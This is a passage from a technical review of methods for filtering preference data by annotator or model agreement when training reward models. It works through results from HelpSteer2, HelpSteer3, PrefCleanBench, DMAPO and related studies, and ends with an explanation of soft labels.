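| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.041 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.011 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.012 | 0.06 |

Nobody relabelled anything at this stage, so the whole rise in agreement from 0.706 to 0.791 came from removing the samples on which people disagreed.

The earlier rise from 0.465 to 0.706 is harder to split among its causes, because the team reports one figure for clearer guidelines, extra votes, the closest-three rule, human review and the removal of annotators. Agreement on verbosity rose by 0.194 in the same stage, although verbosity is almost unrelated to helpfulness. If the team chose the closest three by their helpfulness ratings, that rule would have done little to raise agreement on verbosity, and much of the gain must have come from clearer instructions, review or different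 annotators. If it chose them by all five attributes together, the rule could explain the verbosity gain too.

The preference labels give a cleaner measurement of how much selection raises agreement. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.489 for the raw preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference, on a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". Selection alone raised kappa to 0.843 when they kept the closest three votes and dropped the 10% of pairs with a spread above two points, and then to 0.878 when they dropped a further 22%, whose average rounded to zero. The team had collected these preferences alongside the HelpSteer2 ratings, so the low starting figure suggests that much of the rise in HelpSteer2's helpfulness kappa also came from selection, although people may agree less on preferences than on ratings.

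### HelpSteer2 against three older datasets

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on HelpSteer2 and on three older human-labelled datasets: its predecessor HelpSteer, Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (HH-RLHF), and Open Assistant, which volunteers wrote and rated. They tested the models on RewardBench, which has four main categories. Chat tests whether a model can tell good responses from bad ones, and Chat-Hard whether it can tell great ones from good ones. Safety tests whether it prefers a refusal when a request is unsafe, and Reasoning whether it prefers correct mathematics and code. The overall score is the average of these four, excluding an optional fifth category, Prior Sets.

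| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 66.5 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 | 66.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 67.7 |

HelpSteer2 wins by 10 to 23 points overall, even though it is far smaller than HH-RLHF, which has more than 160,000 comparisons. But the datasets differ in much more than agreement. HelpSteer is the closest match, since its annotators rated the same five attributes, and even there almost everything else changed:

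| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators per response | 1 | 3.41 on average |
| Annotators in total | about 200 | about 1,000 |
| Responses | four per prompt, all from one 43-billion-parameter model | two per prompt, from models of several sizes and generations and from people |
| Average response length | 497 characters | 1,493 characters |
| Prompts | single-turn business tasks, often with long documents | mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, 29% with several turns |
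| Size | more than 37,000 rated responses | 21,362 rated responses |

HelpSteer has no agreement figure because only one person rated each response, so no one can say how much agreement rose between the two datasets.

The responses alone could explain a good part of the gap, because a wider range of quality gives a reward model clearer examples. Helpfulness ratings vary more in HelpSteer2, with a standard deviation of 1.27 against 0.98. The true difference is probably larger, since a single person's rating is noisier than an average of three.

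HelpSteer2's annotators also rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which the team found gave better calibrated scores. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) estimates that 26% of the variation in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings is between prompts, compared with almost none in HelpSteer2. RewardBench only measures whether a model can pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and variation between prompts doesn't help with that.

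The loss function may also have contributed. The HelpSteer2 model learned to predict all five ratings, whereas HH-RLHF records only which response a worker chose, and Wang and colleagues give the richer ratings some of the credit. But *HelpSteer2-Preference* found that, on the HelpSteer2 responses, a model trained to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, while one trained on choices with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scored 91.5. That difference is too small to explain a 15-point lead over HH-RLHF.

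The team combined five predicted ratings into one score with a weighted sum, and searched for the weights that best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench, the same benchmark used to test the model. That gives HelpSteer2 an advantage on the test, though perhaps a slight one, since in the later experiments a model that predicted only helpfulness did slightly better than one with five tuned weights.

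HelpSteer2 loses its advantage on Prior Sets, where it scores 66.5 and the other three score between 66.7 and 68.8. This category contains test data from four older preference datasets: two from Anthropic (one on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and one on helpfulness alone), OpenAI's summary comparisons, and Stanford Human Preferences, which comes from online forums. Wang and colleagues exclude it because it favours models trained on those datasets and because its labels probably contain many errors. They note that models often score below 70% accuracy on such data even after training on the matching training set.

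Familiarity with the data can explain why HH-RLHF comes first, but not why HelpSteer and Open Assistant also match HelpSteer2, since neither is among the sources of Prior Sets. Label errors don't fully explain this either. A Cohere reward model scored 78.2 on Prior Sets, so if the errors are random, they affect at most about 22% of the labels. Random errors at that rate would shrink the difference between two models to 56% of its original size. HelpSteer2's 22.7-point lead over HelpSteer would still be about 13 points, but HelpSteer is ahead by 1.2.

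More likely, the two parts of the test measure different things. HelpSteer2 has no lead in the Chat category, and nearly all its advantage over Open Assistant comes from Chat-Hard and Safety. The HelpSteer2 paper says its data is aimed mainly at telling good responses from excellent ones, which is the task in Chat-Hard. Predicting what forum users or Anthropic's crowd workers preferred is a different task, and high agreement among Nvidia's annotators brought no visible benefit there.

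So the comparison can't show that agreement caused the difference. Wang and colleagues call annotation quality, measured by agreement between annotators, "crucial for model training", but they base this on "initial explorations" whose results they don't report.

### A direct test of the filter

*HelpSteer2-Preference* comes closer to testing the claim. It compares Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct trained on the filtered preferences with the same model trained on the unfiltered preferences, using the same search for good training settings for both.

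| Votes and pairs used | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest three votes, disputed pairs dropped | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Closest three votes, disputed pairs kept | 92.7 | 97.8 | 84.2 | 94.2 | 94.6 |
| All votes, disputed pairs kept | 92.3 | 98.6 | 82.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a smaller, less noisy dataset is better than a larger, noisier one. Their experiment is better designed than the comparison with older datasets, because the prompts, responses and annotators stay the same. Unlike in the experiment by Ali and colleagues, dataset size can't explain the improvement, because the filtered set is smaller.

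The effect is small, however. With 2,985 test items, a score near 93% has a standard error of about half a point. Each figure is also the best of several learning rates and checkpoints, chosen by RewardBench score. In another check, the researchers removed 42 prompts that shared a seven-word phrase with a RewardBench prompt. This changed 0.4% of the data and lowered the score by 0.4 points, which is also the difference between using the closest three votes and using all of them. The one-point gain from dropping disputed pairs is a little more convincing, but confirming it would take repeated training runs.

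The team started all three models from a reward model that scored 93.0 after training on HelpSteer2's filtered ratings. Training on the filtered preferences raised that score by 0.7 points, while including the disputed pairs lowered it slightly. The team did not test using unfiltered data in the first stage as well.

The filter removed only the 10% of pairs with the widest spread, so the result fits the calculation in section 4, in which a mild filter helped and a very strict one did harm. Pairs that averaged out to a tie could not have taught any of the three models much, because the loss weights each pair by preference strength, which is zero for a tie. This weighting helped about as much as the filter did. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, the same filtered data gave 92.7 instead of 93.7.

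### Kappa and performance across the parts of HelpSteer3

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger successor, with 40,476 preference pairs from more than 6,400 annotators. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, coding questions to people who had worked as software engineers, and questions in 13 languages other than English to fluent speakers. As before, the team kept the three votes closest to each other and dropped disputed pairs. The team didn't vary this filter in its experiments, but it did vary which parts of the data it trained on, so parts with different levels of agreement can be compared.

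The table shows results for reward models that were each trained on one part of the data. RM-Bench and JudgeBench are harder tests than RewardBench, and both measure how often a reward model prefers the correct or otherwise better of two responses.

| Part | Pairs | Weighted kappa | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,857 | 0.897 | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| General | 18,638 | 0.896 | 77.1 | 69.7 |
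| Science | 4,918 | 0.894 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.857 | 82.4 | 69.4 |

The specialists who labelled the science and code parts had the same kappa as the generalists. This is weak evidence about whether expertise affects agreement, because the team reports kappa only after selection, and selection could have hidden a large difference in the raw votes.

The order on RM-Bench is the exact reverse of the order by kappa. But the multilingual annotators may not have disagreed more than the others. They worked for a different vendor and more often called a response only slightly better, so their labels cover a narrower range. Kappa measures disagreement relative to that range, so the same amount of disagreement gives a lower kappa. The published kappas and standard deviations imply an average squared difference between two votes of roughly 0.83 for the multilingual part and 0.87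 for the general part. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendor for the other three parts may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, which would raise kappa even if they chose the same responses.

Response length explains much of the multilingual model's lead. RM-Bench varies the style of each response, and its hard items pair a short, correct response with a wrong one that is longer or more heavily formatted. A model trained on the three English parts together, whose labels had a higher kappa than the multilingual labels, picked the correct response 84.6% of the time when both responses were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong one was long. The multilingual model's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

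The code part shows how guidelines can shape a reward model. Annotators had to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an established style, as well as whether it worked. The model trained on their labels got 94.0% of RM-Bench's easy items right, the best result in the comparison, but only 52.2% of the hard ones. On JudgeBench's coding problems, where only correctness counts, it scored 54.8%. The annotators had agreed closely, but they were judging something different from what these tests measure.

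The ranking changed again when the team used the reward models to train policies. Training with the English reward model raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0, while training with the multilingual reward model raised it only to 69.8. Each policy trained on its own reward model's prompts, and the English policy's prompts were more like those in the test. The language model that judges Arena Hard may also share the English reward model's bias towards long answers.

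## Filtering pairs by agreement among models

Repeated human labels are expensive. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that if opinion on a pair is evenly divided, 97 people would have to label it to estimate the split to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. By contrast, six reward models can score the roughly 160,000 training pairs in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (HH) in under six hours on four GPUs, according to Yeh and Li (2025) in *Clean First, Align Later*. Many recent studies therefore use a model-agreement filter, which keeps or discards pairs based on the outputs of reward models or language-model judges.

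Agreement among models doesn't measure the same thing as agreement among people. Models may agree because one response is better, but they may also agree because they were trained on the same preference data or started from the same base model.

### What shared errors do to a filter

Suppose 16% of a dataset's labels are wrong, and a filter removes every pair on which at least four of six reward models prefer the rejected response. Each reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly. In the first version, the models make their mistakes independently. In the second, all six prefer the longer response on a fifth of the pairs, where length is unrelated to quality, and make independent mistakes on the rest.

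| | Independent errors | Shared length habit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between two models | 68% | 82.5% |
| Pairs kept | 84% | 77% |
| Wrong labels among the kept pairs | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Kept pairs in the affected fifth that the longer response wins | 50% | 100% |

The models that share the habit of choosing the longer response agree more often but are no more accurate. The share of wrong labels barely changes, so checking the labels would not reveal much of a problem. But in the fifth of pairs affected by the habit, the longer response won half the time before filtering and wins every time afterwards. The next model can therefore learn from these pairs to prefer longer responses.

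### Ten reward models trained on the same data

*Secrets of RLHF Part II* trained ten reward models on HH, changing only the order of the training examples. It defined a pair's preference strength as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's, averaged over the ten models. This strength was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, so the models on average scored the rejected response higher even after training on the opposite label.

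In one pair with a strength near zero, a user wanted help with a running routine, and both responses ask what kind of running or program the user has in mind. In a pair with a strength of 9.16, one response refuses to give out a singer's home address and the other supplies an address.

The researchers then split the training data into tenths by strength, trained a new reward model on each tenth and tested it on held-out pairs.

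| Position in the ranking by strength | Average gap | Accuracy after training on a tenth from this band |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Below zero | Worse than guessing |
| 20–40% | Around zero | About 50% |
| 40–90% | Above zero | Well above guessing |
| Highest 10% | Largest | Good, but not the best |

Wang and colleagues describe the lowest band as incorrect and the next as ambiguous. However, the poor result for the lowest band is partly due to how the researchers selected its pairs. They put pairs there because the labels contradict the pattern in the rest of the data, so a reward model trained only on those pairs will tend to learn the opposite pattern. That would happen whether the labels were mistakes or the firm preferences of a minority.

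GPT-4's judgments partly support the first reading. On held-out pairs sorted the same way, GPT-4 matched the human label on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 weakest. But GPT-4 may simply share the majority's preferences.

Flipping the labels in the lowest band improved the reward models trained on it. For the strongest tenth of pairs, training loss quickly fell to zero while validation loss rose, which the researchers attribute to simple surface patterns. Label smoothing, described in section 3, slowed this overfitting and improved accuracy.

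For training on the full dataset, the team also added a margin to the loss, so that the reward model had to separate strong pairs by more than weak ones:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\Delta - \hat\mu\big)$$

Here Δ is the score gap during training and μ̂ is the preference strength from the ten models. (The published formula subtracts μ̂ outside the logarithm, where it could not affect training, so this is presumably a misprint.)

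The benefit of the corrections depended on who labelled the test pairs. Reward models trained without flipping or smoothing reached the highest accuracy on the original held-out labels, although it declined after about 4,500 steps. Their accuracy fluctuated on test pairs labelled by GPT-4, while models trained with the corrections stayed steady. A team that tested only on its own annotators' labels would therefore have chosen the uncorrected data.

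The corrected reward models also made PPO more stable. Without a KL penalty, policies trained against the uncorrected models moved away from their starting point rapidly and erratically late in training, while those trained against the corrected models moved at a steady rate. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, the policies improved clearly on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, but less on 100 ordinary requests for help.

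### Filtering by one model's confidence

Lin and colleagues train a single reward model on all the data, measure the absolute gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair, and keep the pairs with the largest gaps. They justify this with an argument about the error from having only one label per pair.

Let p be the share of annotators who would choose the more popular response, and suppose that the label records that choice. Ordinary training treats the label as certain. An ideal loss would count both possible orders, weighted by p and 1 − p. The two losses differ by (1 − p)Δ, so the mean squared error over the dataset is

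$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^2\,\Delta^2\big]$$

Lin and colleagues then split this into two separate averages:

$$\text{MSE} = \big[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (1-\mathbb{E}[p])^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$$

The first factor is small when p is high and similar across pairs, so they conclude that data with large, consistent gaps is better. But the split is valid only if p and Δ are unrelated, and in the Bradley-Terry model p is a function of Δ. Without the split, each pair contributes Δ²/(1 + e^Δ)², which is zero at a gap of 0, peaks at about 0.078 near a gap of 1.3 and falls to 0.020 at a gap of 3. The argument favours wide gaps over moderate ones, but it gives no reason to remove the closest pairs, which the filter discards first.

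The argument for the filter would be stronger if it compared the slopes of the two losses instead, because training uses the slope to update the model. The slopes differ by 1 − p, which falls steadily from one half towards zero as the gap widens. Even then, if labels are random draws from annotators' opinions, adding more pairs would also reduce the error, as section 3 showed.

Because the filter uses the absolute gap, it keeps pairs that the reward model confidently ranks against their labels. Wang and colleagues would flip or smooth those labels. Still, GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often when the reward model was more confident. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge 512 pairs twelve times each. It agreed with the human label on fewer than half the pairs in the fifth with the smallest gaps and on 83% in the fifth with the largest.

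The team trained policies on HH and had GPT-4 compare their responses with the dataset's chosen responses. The table gives win rates, with the size of each subset in brackets. For both kinds of subset, it shows the best result among several sizes.

| Policy and method | Before preference training | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, PPO | 44.1 | 64.8 | 61.5 (70%) | 69.9 (40%) |
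| Llama-2-7B, PPO | 53.1 | 80.1 | 80.5 (40%) | 89.8 (60%) |
| Mistral-7B, PPO | 47.1 | 64.3 | 68.8 (60%) | 75.0 (50%) |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 53.1 | 66.8 | 62.2 (90%) | 73.6 (60%) |

The filtered subsets beat the best random subsets by 6 to 11 points. This comparison is fairer than the one with the full dataset, which gets only one attempt while the filtered data gets several. The number of attempts matters because, with Mistral, even a random 60% of the pairs beat the full dataset by 4.5 points.

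Llama-2 reward models trained on filtered and random subsets had similar accuracy on held-out pairs, so the improvement did not come from better ranking. The models trained on filtered subsets were more confident, and the larger differences in reward may have helped the policies. Results worsened when the filter kept less than about half the data, which Lin and colleagues attribute to reward models learning an oversimplified preference. Very strict filters on human agreement carry the same risk (Section 4).

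### A committee of six reward models

Yeh and Li's benchmark, PrefCleanBench, compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. Their committee consists of six public reward models with high RewardBench scores, and a model disagrees with a label if it scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. For the main experiments, they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored the trained models' responses with a reward model outside the committee. The table gives the average reward for some of the methods.

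| Cleaning method | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels that most of the six reject | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip labels that most of the six reject | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove labels that all six reject | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove labels that GPT-4o rejects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
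| Remove the lowest gaps from eight models trained on the same dataset | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Keep 6,000 complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing labels that most of the committee rejects gives the highest reward on all four datasets and does better than the eight-model method based on Wang and colleagues' approach. Those eight models learned only from the labels they were checking, while the committee adds knowledge from outside the dataset. Its members have up to 70 billion parameters, so part of the gain may come from passing a stronger model's preferences to a weaker one.

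The result for unanimous rejection is strange. The labels that all six models reject are a smaller, more suspect subset of those that most of them reject. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing just that subset nearly halved the reward, yet removing it together with the less suspect labels raised the reward by a third. Two other reward models also scored the policy trained after unanimous filtering below the one trained on uncleaned data, so the choice of reward model doesn't explain the drop. Variation between training runs could be part of the explanation, since Yeh and Li report no repeated runs.

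Removing suspect pairs usually worked better than flipping their labels. In a sample of 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had rejected, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Flipping a label doesn't fix a poor prompt, and Yeh and Li also note that some of the original labels were correct.

This also means that the committee was partly filtering prompts. A method that ignores the labels and keeps 6,000 complex prompts, about 4% of the pairs, raised the reward on HH from 6.00 to 6.72. Some of the committee's gain may therefore be unrelated to wrong labels. Training on random subsets of the same size as the committee's would have helped measure this, but the benchmark doesn't include them.

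Yeh and Li argue that a committee beats a single judge because it removes more pairs in which both responses are bad. They reason that a single judge has to pick one response at random and so keeps about half of these pairs, while a committee gives mixed votes. But their rule removes a pair only when at least four of the six models reject its label. If each model picks at random, that happens 34% of the time, so the committee would keep more of these pairs than a single judge that rejects half. The committee's advantage must have another source, unless GPT-4o, the single judge, often kept pairs because it gave both responses the same score.

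The majority rule raised the average reward in 30 of 32 cases, which covered eight training algorithms on four datasets. One of the two exceptions was a large drop, from 6.92 to 4.31, with Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) on HelpSteer2. On three of the four datasets, the rule helped rDPO, the corrected loss from section 3, about as much as it helped DPO.

The rule raised the reward for all five base models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, on HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but for only three on UltraFeedback and two on HelpSteer2, one of them by just 0.004. HelpSteer2's makers had already dropped the pairs on which people disagreed most, which may have left less for a committee to improve.

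### Whether the judge resembles the committee

The reward model that produced these scores, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, is not on the committee, but it is the same kind of model and belongs to the same Llama 3.1 family as one member. Yeh and Li don't report whether its preference training data overlaps with the committee's. If it does, the policies could score well partly because they fit learned preferences that the scoring model and the committee share.

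They repeated the evaluation of the Llama-3-8B policies with two more reward models, QRM and OffsetBias. QRM has the same developer as a committee member, while OffsetBias's developer has no model on the committee. The majority rule scored higher than uncleaned data in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was QRM on UltraFeedback, where the majority rule scored 0.560 and uncleaned data scored 0.563. The gain on UltraFeedback is therefore doubtful, but QRM, the reward model most closely related to the committee, did not give the committee's rule the most favourable results.

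GPT-4o also compared the policies with those trained on uncleaned data, using 200 prompts per dataset. The policies from the majority rule won or tied 65–77% of the time. Counting ties inflates these figures, since two equally good policies would each score above 50% if there were any ties. On UltraFeedback, all 13 cleaning methods reached 58% or more, although ten lowered the average reward.

GPT-4o was both the judge and the filter in one of the methods, which gives a small test of whether a judge favours policies trained on pairs it selected. It didn't here, as those policies won or tied only 49% of comparisons on HH and 47% on HelpSteer2. Yeh and Li also compared GPT-4o's verdicts with people's on 50 HH prompts and describe the kappa as high, but don't give its value.

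### Three scores from one model

In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) apply a much stricter filter. Their method, DMAPO, selects single responses instead of pairs. Mistral-7B-Instruct writes four responses to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of another language model, Qwen3-8B, then score each response from 1 to 10, the first for helpfulness, the second for factuality and the third for conciseness. A fourth copy looks for flaws and can subtract up to 0.15 points from all three scores.

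A response counts as desirable if every score is at least 7 and undesirable if every score is at most 4, provided the variance of the scores is below 2.5. Only 1,871 of 54,236 responses (3.45%) meet either set of criteria. The team trains Mistral on them with KTO, a method related to DPO that uses single responses marked good or bad.

This rule compares scores for three different qualities, not several judgments of the same one. A long, accurate answer could deserve 9 for factuality and 3 for conciseness, and the filter would discard it even though no evaluator was wrong. The answers that pass are either good or bad in all three respects. The rule therefore works more like selecting pairs with a wide quality gap than like selecting pairs where several annotators chose the same response.

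The three evaluators also aren't very independent. They are the same model with different instructions, and the median variance of their scores is zero, so on at least half the responses they gave the same score for all three qualities.

The table compares DMAPO with versions of it that each lack one part. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4o scores the answers from 1 to 10. IFEval uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions such as a length limit.

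| Training data | Responses | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Mistral) | – | 7.41 | 52.7 |
| Random responses | 1,871 | 7.10 | 52.8 |
| No variance rule, reduced to equal size | 1,871 | 7.20 | 53.3 |
| No variance rule | 4,297 | 7.24 | 53.6 |
| No flaw-finding model | 2,043 | 7.24 | – |
| DMAPO | 1,871 | 7.50 | 57.3 |

Only the full method beats the original model on MT-Bench, by 0.09 points. It beats the random set by 0.40 points, but mostly because training on the random set made Mistral worse. Yao and colleagues don't explain how they marked the random responses good or bad. Most responses scored near the middle of the scale, so any such label would carry little information.

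The comparison without the variance rule also has a problem. The thresholds already keep the three scores within three points of each other. If the scores are whole numbers, as in the paper's examples, the variance rule can reject only scores such as 7, 7 and 10. Yet removing the rule more than doubles the set, so over half of the responses that met the thresholds would need to have such scores. Perhaps this version of the filter applied the thresholds to the average score, in which case the comparison tests more than the variance rule.

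The flaw-finding model's contribution is just as hard to explain. Leaving that model out adds 172 responses and lowers the MT-Bench score by 0.26 points. Using Llama-3.1-70B for the evaluations changes more than a quarter of the selection but lowers the score by only 0.05.

GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, neither of which was used to select the data, compared DMAPO's responses with those of three other trained policies. On 129 held-out prompts, DMAPO's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 to 32 percentage points. On 200 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations not used in training, DMAPO led by 24 to 28 points with GPT-4o as the judge. The second test is more convincing because the 129 prompts in the first appear to match 129 validation responses that had passed the same filter.

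However, neither judge compared DMAPO with the original Mistral or with the models trained on the random set and the set without the variance rule. The closest competitor, a DPO variant called SimPO, was trained on 10,000 existing preference pairs and scored below the original model on MT-Bench. DMAPO was trained on Mistral's own responses, which could explain its lead even if agreement among the evaluators mattered little.

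The filtering had drawbacks. Mistral's score on MT-Bench's maths questions fell from 6.45 to 5.70, possibly because the conciseness evaluator penalised long derivations. Maths scores fell even further with SimPO and DPO, so conciseness is unlikely to be the whole cause. The selected responses were also slightly less varied than a random set, covering 184 of 200 topic clusters compared with the random set's 187. Creating the data and training on it took 13.8 GPU-hours, while DPO took 2.0.

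With Llama-3.1-8B, the filter accepted almost the same share of responses, but the trained model scored 7.80 on MT-Bench, below the original model's 7.85. It gained 0.7 points on IFEval, the same as DPO. Yao and colleagues therefore claim only that the filter behaves similarly on both models, not that it improves models in general.

They also warn that agreement among evaluators does not guarantee correctness, because evaluators can share factual, cultural or stylistic biases. Such biases were hard to detect in their tests with other evaluators. GPT-4o-mini selected about 75% of the same responses as Qwen3-8B, and the resulting policies performed almost equally well. Two model families could agree this often because both select good answers or because both favour the same style. The team could not distinguish these explanations because it had no human labels for the full set of responses.

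### Pairs that are too difficult

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that many of the labels models reject are correct but too difficult for the model to learn from, whereas people who filter out these labels usually assume they are wrong. This is a different team from the one that ran the label-flipping experiments in section 3.

They split a dataset in half, trained a policy on each half with DPO, and measured its loss on the pairs in the other half. They did this three times and called a pair difficult if its average loss was high. A high loss means the policies tend to rank the pair contrary to its label, so removing difficult pairs also filters by model agreement. But each policy scored only pairs it had not trained on, unlike the ten reward models in *Secrets of RLHF Part II*.

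Some pairs were consistently harder to learn than others. In 40 training runs with different models and data samples, policies learned 300 test pairs in a similar order. Leaving out the difficult pairs improved the policies across four base models and two datasets. On UltraFeedback, the researchers kept the easier half. Presenting the remaining pairs in order of difficulty worked about as well as shuffling them, so the benefit came from leaving pairs out.

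On AlpacaEval 2, training on the selected data gave win rates 9–16% higher than ordinary DPO. This was not a fully independent test, because the researchers had chosen to keep half of UltraFeedback after experiments on the same 805 prompts with a different judge.

Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs in a small, high-quality dataset to test whether those pairs were mislabelled. This did not prevent the drop in performance. They conclude that wrong labels are not the main cause, but the test can detect errors only if most of the flipped labels were wrong to begin with. If 30% were wrong, flipping them all would leave 70% wrong. Wang and colleagues found that flipping helped, but they flipped only the lowest 20% of a noisier dataset.

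The better evidence comes from models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 policies on pairs sorted from easy to difficult. They estimated that performance peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter policy and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter policy. This suggests that some pairs that harm a small model can help a larger one. The same pattern could also appear if larger models just tolerate wrong labels better.

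Under either explanation, a filter built from small models may throw away pairs that a larger policy could learn from. The policies in this section have at most 14 billion parameters, so the gains from filtering may be smaller for the much larger models that companies deploy.

In an experiment at Meta, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a use for examples on which a model's answers conflict. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, they trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether content broke a policy. They first sampled six answers to each of 677 examples. They classed an example as easy if all six answers were correct, hard if all six were wrong, and disputed otherwise.

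| Training examples | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 |
| Easy and disputed | 601 | 0.86 |
| Easy | 566 | 0.79 |
| Disputed | 61 | 0.88 |

The 61 disputed examples did as well as the full set, while the easy ones did much worse. The reported subset sizes don't add up, and the number of easy examples was probably 540. Liu and colleagues say that removing hard examples consistently improved performance, but F1, an accuracy measure that balances missed violations against false alarms, was 0.87 with the hard examples and 0.86 without them.

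The training method explains why disputed examples were so useful. The model gives several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward Rᵢ with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

The model learns to repeat answers with a positive Aᵢ and avoid those with a negative one. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, they all get the same accuracy reward, which gives the model nothing to learn from. DPO doesn't need a mix of correct and wrong answers, because each pair already contains one response labeled better and one labeled worse. The moderation examples also had expert labels, so disagreement among the six answers reflected the model's uncertainty. In preference data, disagreement may instead mean that the label is in doubt.

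## Training on disagreement instead of removing it

Most of the filters described so far treat a split vote as a sign that a pair is less useful. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues instead that when people systematically disagree about an item, models should be trained on the distribution of their votes rather than on the majority answer. Whether this holds for preference data depends on why the votes split. If annotators misread the responses, a model trained to match their votes also learns their mistakes.

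### Why annotators split

Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement in the individual votes from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They selected pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, excluding pairs where every annotator saw a tie or had only a slight preference. These disputed pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

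The paper calls all the disputed pairs "diverging preferences", but their frequency doesn't show what caused them. In the slip dataset from section 2, random mistakes alone would split four votes on half the pairs.

The researchers therefore read samples of disputed pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

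| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| | Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
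| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Made-up facts, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one model answers in 356 words and the other in 53. In another, the user tells the model to pretend to be a database server. One response describes itself as a server, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input.

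Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements come from personal taste rather than annotator error. But they inferred the causes from the responses instead of asking the annotators. They also coded only disputed pairs. If one response is much longer in 38% of undisputed pairs too, verbosity doesn't explain why annotators disagreed on the disputed ones.

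The "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, but some of those disagreements are probably label errors too. An annotator who overlooked a made-up fact made a label error, unlike one who noticed it but gave it less weight. The taxonomy shows that most disputed pairs contain something careful people could disagree about. Asking the same annotators again would show whether they actually disagreed about it.

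### How soft labels work

Suppose three annotators prefer response A and one prefers B. A majority label records only that A won. A soft label sets the training target at 0.75, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = -0.75\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.25\,\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where Δ is the score gap in favour of A. The slope of this loss is σ(Δ) − 0.75, which is zero when Δ = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. If the gap grows beyond that, the loss rises again. With a majority label, the slope is σ(Δ) − 1, which is always negative, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. A vote of 4 to 0 has no finite best gap even with a soft label.

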